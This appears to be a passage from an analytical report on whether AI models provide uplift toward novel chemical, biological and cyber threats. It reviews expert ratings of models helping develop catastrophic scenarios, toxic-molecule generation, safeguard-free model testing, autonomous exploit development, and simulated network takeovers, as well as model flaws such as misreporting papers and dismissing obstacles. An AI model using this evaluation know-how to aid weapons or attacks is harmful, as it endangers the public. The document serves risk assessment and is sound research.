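Anthropic also asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to rate how much the model helped, from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A score of 3 means using it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a score of 4 means it provided insights that few experts could.

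Only three of the experts were chemists. Two of them considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and about as helpful as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of 0.

Three ratings can establish very little. Two of the three chemists found the model as helpful as a specialist, which is consistent with anywhere from about 9% to 99% of all such chemists finding it so (95% confidence interval). The average score of 2 is also of little use, because no chemist gave that score (two gave 3 and one gave 0) and the margin of error would be wider than the whole scale.

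The chemists may have disagreed because they worked on different problems, differed in their skill at using the model, or had different ideas of what a simple web search can find. An expert who already knows the literature may also see little value in a good summary of it. The experts generally used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic says this version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. If that happened in chemistry too, it might have lowered an expert's score.

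The ratings also lack a control group. The chemists estimated how much the model had helped, but nobody measured what they could have done in the same time without it.

Anthropic's automated weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 cover only biology, so its judgement about chemical weapons depends heavily on these few expert opinions. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the second decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it.

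### Proposing new molecules

The best-known challenge to the hypothesis in chemistry came from drug-design software, not a language model. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that in less than six hours a company's software had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included known chemical weapons that were missing from the software's training data, as well as many new molecules, some of which it predicted would be more toxic than the known weapons.

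Proposing a molecule is only the first step, so the AI's unpublished designs refute the strong form of the hypothesis less clearly than they appear to. Urbina and colleagues did not check whether the molecules could be made, find a way to make them, make them, or test whether they had the predicted effects. News coverage tended to blur the difference between proposing a molecule and showing that it works. The Verge's headline was "AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours", although some of the molecules were already known and the rest were untested predictions.

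New molecules are also easy to find. Chemists often estimate that around 10^60 small, drug-like molecules could exist, and they have made only a tiny fraction of them. A program that joined atoms according to simple rules would produce many unpublished molecules. Being unpublished is therefore a weak test of novelty, like a theorem's absence from a mathematical library, and a useful discovery also needs the right properties.

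Even when software predicts those properties well, most of the molecules it selects can lack them. Suppose a company searches a million molecules for a powerful new sweetener, and 100 of them qualify. If its software identifies all 100 but also wrongly selects 1% of the others, it will produce a list of about 10,100 molecules. Only about 1 in 100 of those will be powerful sweeteners, and the company will need laboratory tests to find them.

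The known weapons on Urbina and colleagues' list are the best evidence that the model's predictions had some value, because other scientists had already established their toxicity. The model found these weapons without having seen them, which shows that a model can learn a general pattern from documented molecules and apply it to others. This fits the evidence from language models that methods carry over to new cases.

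The result from Urbina and colleagues is much weaker evidence of uplift, because they were specialists using their own company's software and did not compare its proposals with those of chemists working without it. Another common reply is that known chemical weapons are already deadly, so someone who can't make those would gain little from a list of new ones. This is convincing for novices but less so for a skilled and well-funded team, which could make and test some of the proposals. The result therefore bears mainly on novel-threat thresholds, which concern such teams.

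### Testing a proposal in the laboratory

In a harmless case from June 2026, AI's proposals did reach the laboratory. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an AI chemistry system from the company Molecule.one, to improve a reaction used in drug research. GPT-5.4 found what OpenAI calls a surprising additive that increased the yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction produces).

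According to R&D World, an automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Human chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand, and 11 had higher yields with an additive. If the additive made no difference, a result at least that good would happen about 3% of the time.

This is better evidence of discovery than the 2022 result because the laboratory measured the outcome. It suggests that AI can contribute to new chemistry as well as to documented procedures, though improving a known reaction is only modestly novel. The automated laboratory may have mattered as much as the model because it made each idea much quicker to check, which AI needs according to the verifiability explanation. A chemist working by hand could not try thousands of reactions in a reasonable time,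 so the same model would probably be less useful in an ordinary laboratory.

The project didn't measure how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, because no team of chemists used the same equipment without the model. Such a team might also have found the additive, or a better one. Measuring uplift would require giving several teams of chemists the same automated laboratory and unsolved problem, and giving only half of them a language model.

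## Tests on novel biological and scientific problems

Nobody knows the best possible yield for the reaction that GPT-5.4 improved, so it is hard to judge how good the model's contribution was. Other tests of discovery avoid this problem by using questions that researchers have already answered, but whose answers models cannot have read. Graders can then compare a model's answer with the researchers' answer, and the model cannot get a high score from memory.

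### Keeping answers out of the training data

The most reliable method uses measurements that a laboratory has made but never released. Suppose a bakery has privately rated 1,000 bread recipes. It could show a model 800 of them with their ratings, ask it to predict the ratings of the other 200, and check the predictions against its records. The bakery could reuse the test for every new model, as long as it kept the ratings secret.

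Researchers can use unpublished scientific findings to test a model's broader ability to draw surprising conclusions from facts that are already public. The test works only until the findings are published, because later models will probably train on the paper.

Researchers can also test a model on papers published after its training ended. *ResearchBench* (2025) automatically extracts the research question, the ideas that inspired the work, and the resulting hypothesis from scientific papers. Models must then find the inspiring ideas, form a hypothesis, and rank competing hypotheses. Because the extraction is automatic, researchers can in principle build a new test from recent papers whenever the old one has leaked into training data. However, a model that can search the web might still find the papers.

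Even when a test hides the answer, the methods for reaching it can be well documented. A model could predict the bakery's ratings with statistical techniques that thousands of tutorials explain. Most of these tests therefore require adaptation or combination, two of the four grades of novelty. A good score shows that a model can produce results nobody has published, but not that it can invent new methods.

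### A danger that was not yet public

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote a 299-page report about a biological danger, published in December 2024. The scientists involved had all been sceptical at first, so the conclusion was evidently not obvious even to leading biologists. Before publication, Esvelt used the report to test whether AI could help other biologists reach the same conclusion. He describes the results in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

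Twelve people with graduate training in biology who didn't know about the report had an hour to predict the consequences of a scenario it covers. Esvelt randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, along with web search. The other two had only web search. Copies of the same model then graded the answers against a rubric based on the report. Esvelt also graded a 2010 magazine article on a related subject, to show what anyone could already find online.

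Finally, he himself questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. He tried not to reveal anything that would earn points on the rubric, and after 15 minutes he submitted each model's summary of the conversation for grading.

| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Sonnet (average of 10) | 28.5 |
| Biologists with web search only (average of 2) | 43.5 |
| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
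| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, but it could hardly have been with only two people in one group. Two people can place among twelve in 66 ways, so a two-sided rank test would reach the usual standard of significance only if those two came first and second, or last and second to last. The study therefore can't show whether Sonnet made the biologists' answers better or worse, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, because the ten biologists with the model scored lower on average than an old magazine article.

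Sonnet often misled participants with a wrong claim about the scenario, and they mostly accepted it. Esvelt repeatedly asked each model for examples, further reasoning and reappraisal, whether or not its answers were right. Sonnet then reached the report's main conclusions, while Haiku did not correct its mistake. Sonnet apparently had the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability, but people who did not already know the answer could not elicit them.

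From these results, Esvelt proposes four stages of model capability.

| Stage | Who can get the model to reason correctly about the danger | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, including experts who already know about it | Haiku |
| 2 | Experts who already know about it | Sonnet |
| 3 | Experts who do not know about it | None |
| 4 | People with no training | None |

A model at Stage 2 provides little uplift in discovering a danger, because only someone who has already discovered it can get the right answer. Such a model is useful as a warning. If scientists who privately know about a danger found that a new model could reason about it, the developer would have time to add safeguards before a later model revealed the danger to others. Finding enough such scientists for every new model would be difficult, so Esvelt suggests that one AI system could question the new model at length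 while another, trained to recognize the particular danger, reads the transcripts.

The strong form of the hypothesis implies that models will never reach Stage 3, because the danger is undocumented. The weak form predicts that models can reach it, but only after they learn to help with known threats. Esvelt's study is consistent with both, since no model in it got past Stage 2.

The stages are a tentative proposal, based on one danger and one expert questioner. Esvelt notes that a model could jump from Stage 1 to Stage 3, giving developers no warning, and that the same model could be at different stages for different dangers. It is also unclear how much of Sonnet's high score was due to Esvelt's knowledge, though he acknowledges that he almost certainly did better by knowing which tangents to avoid. If someone who did not know the answer could have got a similar score by asking equally persistent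 questions, Sonnet was closer to Stage 3 than it seemed.

Nobody can run the same test properly on today's models, since they have probably trained on the published report.

### From science questions to research projects

Results on a single problem are weak evidence about discovery in general. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a much broader test, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which has 1,125 questions and eight research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts started with projects that interested them, divided these into 43 kinds of research task, and wrote questions about each kind or adapted them from existing data.

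| Test | Best score |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (general science questions) | 86% |
| Discovery questions in materials science | 75% |
| Discovery questions in biology | 71% |
| Discovery questions in chemistry | 60% |
| Discovery questions in physics | 60% |

Song and colleagues argue that the gap between the first score and the others shows that knowing science is different from doing research. That is plausible, but the discovery questions might just be harder. The gap is also weak evidence about whether models do better on well-documented problems, because the researchers took many questions from public databases and some from older tests, so models may have seen some answers in training.

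The differences within each subject are more informative. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about planning how to make a molecule, but only 23% on questions about working out a molecule's structure from one type of measurement. The leading models from different companies tended to do badly on the same tasks and often gave the same wrong answers. The researchers suspect this is because the models trained on similar text, which would fit the idea that AI does better on well-documented tasks. The tasks could also be hard for all language models for some other reason.

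In the eight projects, a model proposed a solution, a computer program evaluated it, and the model used the result to propose a better one. In one project, models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons respond most strongly to an electric field. Three models found it within 100 suggestions. A random selection of 100 compounds would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

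Surprisingly, the same models were poor at answering questions about such compounds. On making molecules, the models did well on questions about individual reactions, but when they had to plan a whole sequence of reactions, many of their plans were invalid and they did no better than older specialized software. A model's exam results can therefore understate or overstate its usefulness in research.

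The projects offer some support for the weak form of the hypothesis. The models brought the largest improvements in projects with abundant, well-organized public data and well-established knowledge, such as finding the equation behind a set of measurements. A program evaluated the models' suggestions in every project, so ease of checking does not readily explain why some projects went better than others. But the models did badly at planning reactions, which is also well documented, so documentation seems to be helpful but not sufficient.

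Song and colleagues compared the models with other software, not with people working alone, so their results don't measure uplift. They found that GPT-5 gained little from reasoning for longer and was only slightly better than OpenAI's earlier o3, which they took as a sign of diminishing returns. But the newest models in the study date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. In Reilly and colleagues' 2026 test, the best agents were still poor at choosing the next experiment, so some of the gap between knowledge and research probably remains.

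### Top scores on a well-specified new problem

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 includes two tests based on unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model received RNA sequences, each with a number measuring an undisclosed property. It had to predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences with the highest numbers it could achieve. Because the property was undisclosed, the model had to find the pattern in the data rather than recall it.

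Dyno had already given the test to 57 people, who had two to three hours to complete it. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 made eight separate attempts, each limited to two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

The prediction score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model orders the sequences perfectly and about 0 if it orders them at random. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. On design, its average score was above the 75th percentile. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top human performers on problems of this type. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 assessment, describes the earlier Mythos Preview as the first model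 to nearly match leading experts on this test.

Mythos 5.1 did even better when it had 24 hours, twice as many tokens, and eight graded reports from Mythos Preview's attempts to study. This suggests that it can learn from earlier results, as researchers do during a project. The people didn't have these reports, so their scores are not comparable with this result.

The second test concerned the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Mythos 5.1 had to estimate how likely each of 1,000 unpublished variants was to assemble correctly. It had no measurements of similar variants to learn from and could submit its answers only once. It did better than a simple application of a specialized protein model, using only its general knowledge and reasoning. No people took this test, so it is unclear how difficult experts would find it.

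Neither test measured uplift directly, because Mythos 5.1 worked alone in both. But the model completed the whole job, so a biologist who knew little about machine learning could probably get a similar result by giving it the data, and would almost certainly do worse without AI. This is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because nobody had published the answers.

This result fits the weak form more easily, since the model could use well-documented methods of data analysis. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar success, in which Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a machine-learning model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Beating a published score is also a well-specified goal that gives an AI a clear measure of its progress.

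### Few new ideas on open-ended problems

Mythos 5.1 was much less impressive when expert biologists asked it to help develop new catastrophic scenarios. They gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also evaluated Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 no higher. No expert had yet given any model the top rating of 4.

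The experts found the model very good at reviewing research and at high-level planning. They considered most of the resulting scenarios largely feasible, but the model rarely contributed ideas they thought were new. It tended to produce the same design however they worded the request. It reliably combined and extended published work, but when it went beyond that, the experts had to separate promising ideas from speculation themselves.

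Anthropic also found errors that would be hard for a less experienced person to notice. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. The model hardly ever invented references, but it occasionally misreported the conclusions of real papers. It made optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then it readily changed its position. Users who knew what to question caught more of the mistakes.

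Reports differ on how well the model criticizes other people's ideas. Anthropic concluded overall that the model builds on a user's assumptions even when they are weak. But some of Anthropic's science fellows, who tried the same kind of task, said that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them choose among options. The fellows still needed their scientific knowledge to ask useful questions, and reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible.

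A defensive exercise gave more encouraging results. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had an expert in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists.

The teams with plant-disease experts scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have completed the task without the model.

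These results suggest that AI can help trained biologists work outside their own specialty. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems, including one trade-off missing from the model's output. But five teams are too few to measure that advantage. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Every team also used AI, so the exercise does not show how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it.

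| Task for Mythos 5.1 | How Anthropic judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Comparison with unpublished data | About level with the top human performers |
| Predicting which protein shells assemble | Comparison with unpublished data | Better than a simple use of a specialized protein model |
| Planning to protect a crop, with biologists | Ratings by independent experts | Generalists close to specialists |
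| Developing catastrophic scenarios, with experts | Ratings and comments by experts | Useful help but few new ideas |

Ease of checking explains this pattern better than documentation does, since all four tasks asked for something unpublished. In the RNA task, the model could set aside some of the data and use it to check its own predictions within minutes. A new biological plan may take months of laboratory work to check, and someone first has to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing.

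However, open-ended tasks also differ from automatically scored ones in that they take longer and involve choosing the problem as well as solving it. Success may also require more novelty when humans grade the work. A sequence with a high automatic score counts as a success even if the designer used a conventional method, whereas an expert might reject an equally conventional plan as unoriginal.

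### What changed with Mythos 5.2

Later models in 2026 improved the speed of the work more clearly than its originality. In its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. It found no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran exercises in which teams used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one in biology and one about rare-earth metals; Mowshowitz quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Opus 5.5. If the teams had 16 hours (about two working days), this implies that they worked roughly seven times as fast as they could have without AI. Most participants (13 of 16 in one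 scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model.

No report from any model had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team with expertise in the subject of the biological scenario got the highest overall score, so specialist knowledge still seemed to matter. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new or important.

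Saving a team a lot of time does not necessarily bring it closer to a new weapon if the resulting plan would probably fail. But a team skilled enough to recognize a bad plan could reject it and try another much sooner. Faster work on ordinary research tasks might therefore help such a team make discoveries even if the model had no original ideas.

These findings also concern only one kind of discovery. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release. The same model can evidently solve some open theoretical problems but is poor at judging whether an idea in biology is new and practical. Other people had already identified the physics problems, so the model did not have to decide what was worth solving.

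### Few experts and no outside verdict

Anthropic's decision to place both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 is reasonable on the public evidence, but it depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts. Mythos 5.1 had already reached the level Anthropic considers notable on both tests with unpublished data. Anthropic treats reaching that level as necessary but not sufficient evidence of CB-2 abilities, so expert judgement, which is much harder to reproduce than a test score, decided the outcome.

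Expert exercises are also slow. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* criticizes Anthropic for skipping them, for lack of time, when it assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test. Mahajan agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5 but considers its reasoning deeply flawed. If models keep improving quickly, developers may often have to choose between delaying a release and relying on automated tests that no longer distinguish one model from the next.

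Weak elicitation might also have made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is. In the RNA test, its million tokens would have cost about $50, whereas two or three hours of a top specialist's time could cost several hundred dollars. Models often do better on hard problems when they use more computing power. Mythos 5.1 scored higher when it had earlier reports and a larger token allowance, which is consistent with this pattern, although the reports themselves may have caused the improvement. A well-funded team could spend far more than either amount, so the standard test might understate what such a team could achieve.

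The expert panel's tests may also have understated the model's ability. Anthropic suspects that the version most of the experts used, which lacked the usual safeguards, was somewhat worse at open-ended scientific work than the final model. The company saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

Mowshowitz doubts that this way of testing would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Each new model has been a little better than the last, so it is easy to keep concluding that nothing important has changed. Deciding in advance what feasibility score would cross the threshold would make this gradual improvement harder to miss.

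Outside organizations helped with some tests. Dyno graded the sequence designs, and the Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise with Anthropic. But Anthropic published no independent judgement of whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, although it had given outside evaluators access to a similar version to assess other risks. An independent reviewer could examine the unpublished plans and the experts' comments, ask follow-up questions, and publish a verdict without revealing dangerous details.

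## Cyber tests: known flaws and undiscovered flaws

Software allows a cleaner test of whether AI helps more with well-documented procedures than with novel discovery than most other fields do. Finding out whether a new biological plan would work can take months, but claims about software are usually quicker to settle. If an AI agent reports that a certain input makes a program fail, a computer can check by running the program on that input. Researchers can also give an agent the same flaw twice, once with its public description and once without. The program and the check stay the same, so a consistent difference in success must come from the description.

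### Known flaws, hidden descriptions and zero-days

When someone reports a security flaw, the software's makers normally write a fix, and a public database gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and a brief description. Many computers run for months without the fix, so attackers can still exploit a flaw long after it becomes public. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, and somebody has to find it before anyone can exploit it.

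Descriptions of published flaws often tell an attacker what to target but lack step-by-step instructions for exploiting it. Exploiting a published flaw is therefore often closer to adapting a published procedure than to repeating one.

Most tests imitate a zero-day by taking a known flaw and hiding its description from the agent. But the model may have read about the flaw during training, and because someone has already found it, it may be easier to find than flaws that are still undiscovered. Searching for real zero-days avoids both problems, but then nobody can tell how many flaws the agent missed.

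### How the gap has narrowed

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in real software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) within five attempts when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Eleven of the flaws dated from after the end of GPT-4's training data, and the agent exploited nine of those when given the descriptions, so memory does not explain the high score.

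Even without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of the five. The description evidently helped with more than identifying the flaw. Perhaps it led the agent to pursue one idea rather than several.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications. It reports success rates of up to 25% with a description of the flaw and 13% without one, but these figures are shaky because its abstract gives 13% as the best result overall. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results, lists 12.5% with the description and 10% without, and mentions that a later audit found problems with the original test. Both gaps are far smaller than the 80 points in the 2024 study, but mainly because the agents did badly even with the description. One agent did better without it because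 it could exploit an easier flaw than the one described.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test with clearer results. It collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects and asked agents to produce an input that triggers each flaw, which is easier than exploiting it. An agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 9% of cases when given a description of the flaw and 3.5% without one. It also triggered 5 of the 142 flaws (3.5%) that became public after the model's training data ended, so it was probably not relying on memory.

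In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair software flaws. In one condition, the agent received an input that triggers the flaw and a record of the resulting crash. In the other, it received only the software and had to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it.

| Model | Task | With information about the flaw | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Exploit the flaw | 87% | 7% |
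| GPT-4o | Exploit the flaw | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | Trigger the flaw | 9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (late 2025) | Repair the flaw | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Repair the flaw | 87% | 66% |

The flaws and tasks differ between rows, so only the last two rows are close to a fair comparison over time. GPT-5.2-Codex was 2.8 times as successful with information about the flaw as without it, while GPT-5.4 was only 1.3 times as successful. The newer model was tested on a larger set of flaws, but the gap between success with and without that information also narrowed for Anthropic's and Google's models.

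These repair figures slightly overstate the agents' ability, because an agent without information could succeed by finding any flaw in the software. GPT-5.4 found and fixed the particular flaw on record in only 22% of cases. That is still about six times GPT-4.1's rate for triggering a particular flaw without its description, even though GPT-5.4 also had to repair the flaw.

Results also depend on spending. Shi and colleagues normally limited each attempt to $10 and 90 minutes. When they removed the cost limit for Claude Opus 4.6, the share of cases in which it found and triggered a flaw rose from 40% to 66%. Some failures to find undocumented flaws may therefore be due to small budgets rather than inability.

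These percentages don't measure uplift, because a description also helps people who work without AI. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, while automated testing tools take a median of 324 days to find a new one in the projects they monitor.

### When finding is easier than exploiting

In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit many flaws that it could not find. By early 2026, the reverse was true for at least one hard target, the Firefox browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

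Part of the reason is that browsers have layers of defences, whereas the web applications in the 2024 study were mostly much easier to attack. But the result also shows that documentation is a poor guide to difficulty. A public description reveals where a flaw is, but a model that is good at finding flaws can still fail at the remaining work.

*ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software, supports the same conclusion. The models received a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw within two hours in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the same tools.

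Such skills have spread quickly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and software flaws, describes a similar browser test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 14%. GLM 5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview.

### Thousands of unknown flaws

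AI was already finding zero-days in 2025. Wang and colleagues ran agents on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects and confirmed by hand 7 previously unknown flaws found with GPT-4.1 and 22 found with GPT-5. Both models found four of the same flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

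Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a security flaw. It almost always worked without further human help. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old and was in an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

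A model can find many flaws this way even if most runs fail. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly a thousand projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated programs, about one for every 700 runs, while Opus 4.6 didn't gain full control of any.

At first, outsiders could not verify most of this, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no fix and Anthropic could not safely publish the details. Later evidence supports the company. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms had assessed 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6%. Many were in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years. Lbath and colleagues also report that in October 2026, agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, another freely downloadable model, reported flaws in one company's software, and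 94.5% of those flaws were real. These rates measure how often a reported flaw is real, not what share of all the flaws a model finds.

Cheng and colleagues ran a smaller test with 12 known flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 became public after the models' training data ended, and the models had to find them without a description. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, with up to eight attempts at each. The models were rediscovering flaws that people had already found, but they could not have recalled them from training, and the fixed list makes clear which flaws each model missed.

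Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests large uplift, but it is an anecdote with no control group or count of failures, and engineers at a leading AI company are not typical novices.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack usually requires more than one flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no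 model could solve before April 2025.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second network, which was meant to resemble industrial control systems. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version completed this network in 3 of 10 attempts and the first network in 6 of 10.

These tests measure how well a model can combine many steps, not whether it can discover zero-days. They also make attacks easier than they would be in practice, because the networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

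### Trials with people

Few trials have compared people doing security tasks with and without AI, and the largest randomized one used models from 2025. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran it for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026 and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave 157 people, including both novices and people with technical skills, three simulated attacks of differing difficulty. Half of the participants could use leading chatbots.

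| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest attack | +18 points | +5 points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, with AI compared to without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Most effects on completing attacks were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping them throughout. This roughly fits the hypothesis, since introductory knowledge is the best documented. But early questions may also have been easier, and technical participants may have had less room to improve. Refusals probably reduced uplift, because half of the people with AI ran into them.

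The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers sometimes had to deal with a stalled process, but their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge.

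This study tested models and did not include a new trial with people. But the agents completed the challenges from start to finish, so if novices could start an agent and wait, their success rate on the harder challenges would rise from almost zero to nearly 100%. Nobody has yet measured how many novices could install the agent, give it a suitable goal and notice when it was stuck.

Evidence from competitions is harder to interpret because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Hack The Box, a company that runs security contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89-fold on medium-difficulty tasks and narrowed to 1.69-fold among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. According to IT Brief New Zealand's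 *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), less-skilled teams had weaker results with AI, which seems to contradict Aguirre and colleagues' finding that novices gained most. The randomized trial is better evidence on this point because its participants did not choose whether to use AI, although its difference between skill levels is uncertain.

Other human studies provide little evidence about attacks. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with no hacking experience solved four of five challenges using an AI tool, but the study had only one participant and no control group, so it cannot establish uplift. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested administrators on a defensive task, reviewing the rules for who may log in to an organisation's systems. With AI they were 48% more accurate on average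 and finished 43% faster. Such reviews are part of administrators' ordinary work, so the trial shows that AI can help trained people with familiar tasks.

None of these studies asked people to search for undiscovered flaws. In public records, Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits for reported flaws in 2026 went to finders who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping newcomers make discoveries, but a first-time finder may be an experienced programmer, and few records mention which tools people used. A direct test would give security experts and ordinary programmers matched pieces of software, give half of each group an AI agent, and count the new flaws that the software's makers confirm.

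### New discoveries or familiar mistakes?

A zero-day counts as a novel discovery under the definition used so far, because nobody had published it. But AI may find zero-days by recognizing well-documented kinds of mistake in places where nobody had noticed them, much as a proofreader uses standard spelling rules to find unreported mistakes in a new book.

Much of the evidence fits this account. Most of the tests concern memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Programmers have written about these flaws for decades, and Wang and colleagues cite industry reports that they make up more than 70% of severe flaws. Most of the zero-days that Carlini and colleagues discuss are also memory-safety flaws. The known flaws in *CyberGym* very probably required no new idea, since automated tools that feed programs random inputs had already found them all.

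The account is less convincing for flaws that survived years of such testing. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a video program that intensive automated testing and human reviewers had missed. If finding it only required recognizing a familiar mistake, someone might well have found it sooner. But people may have lacked time rather than insight. Carlini and colleagues asked each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, and few organisations could afford to pay an expert to study every file that closely.

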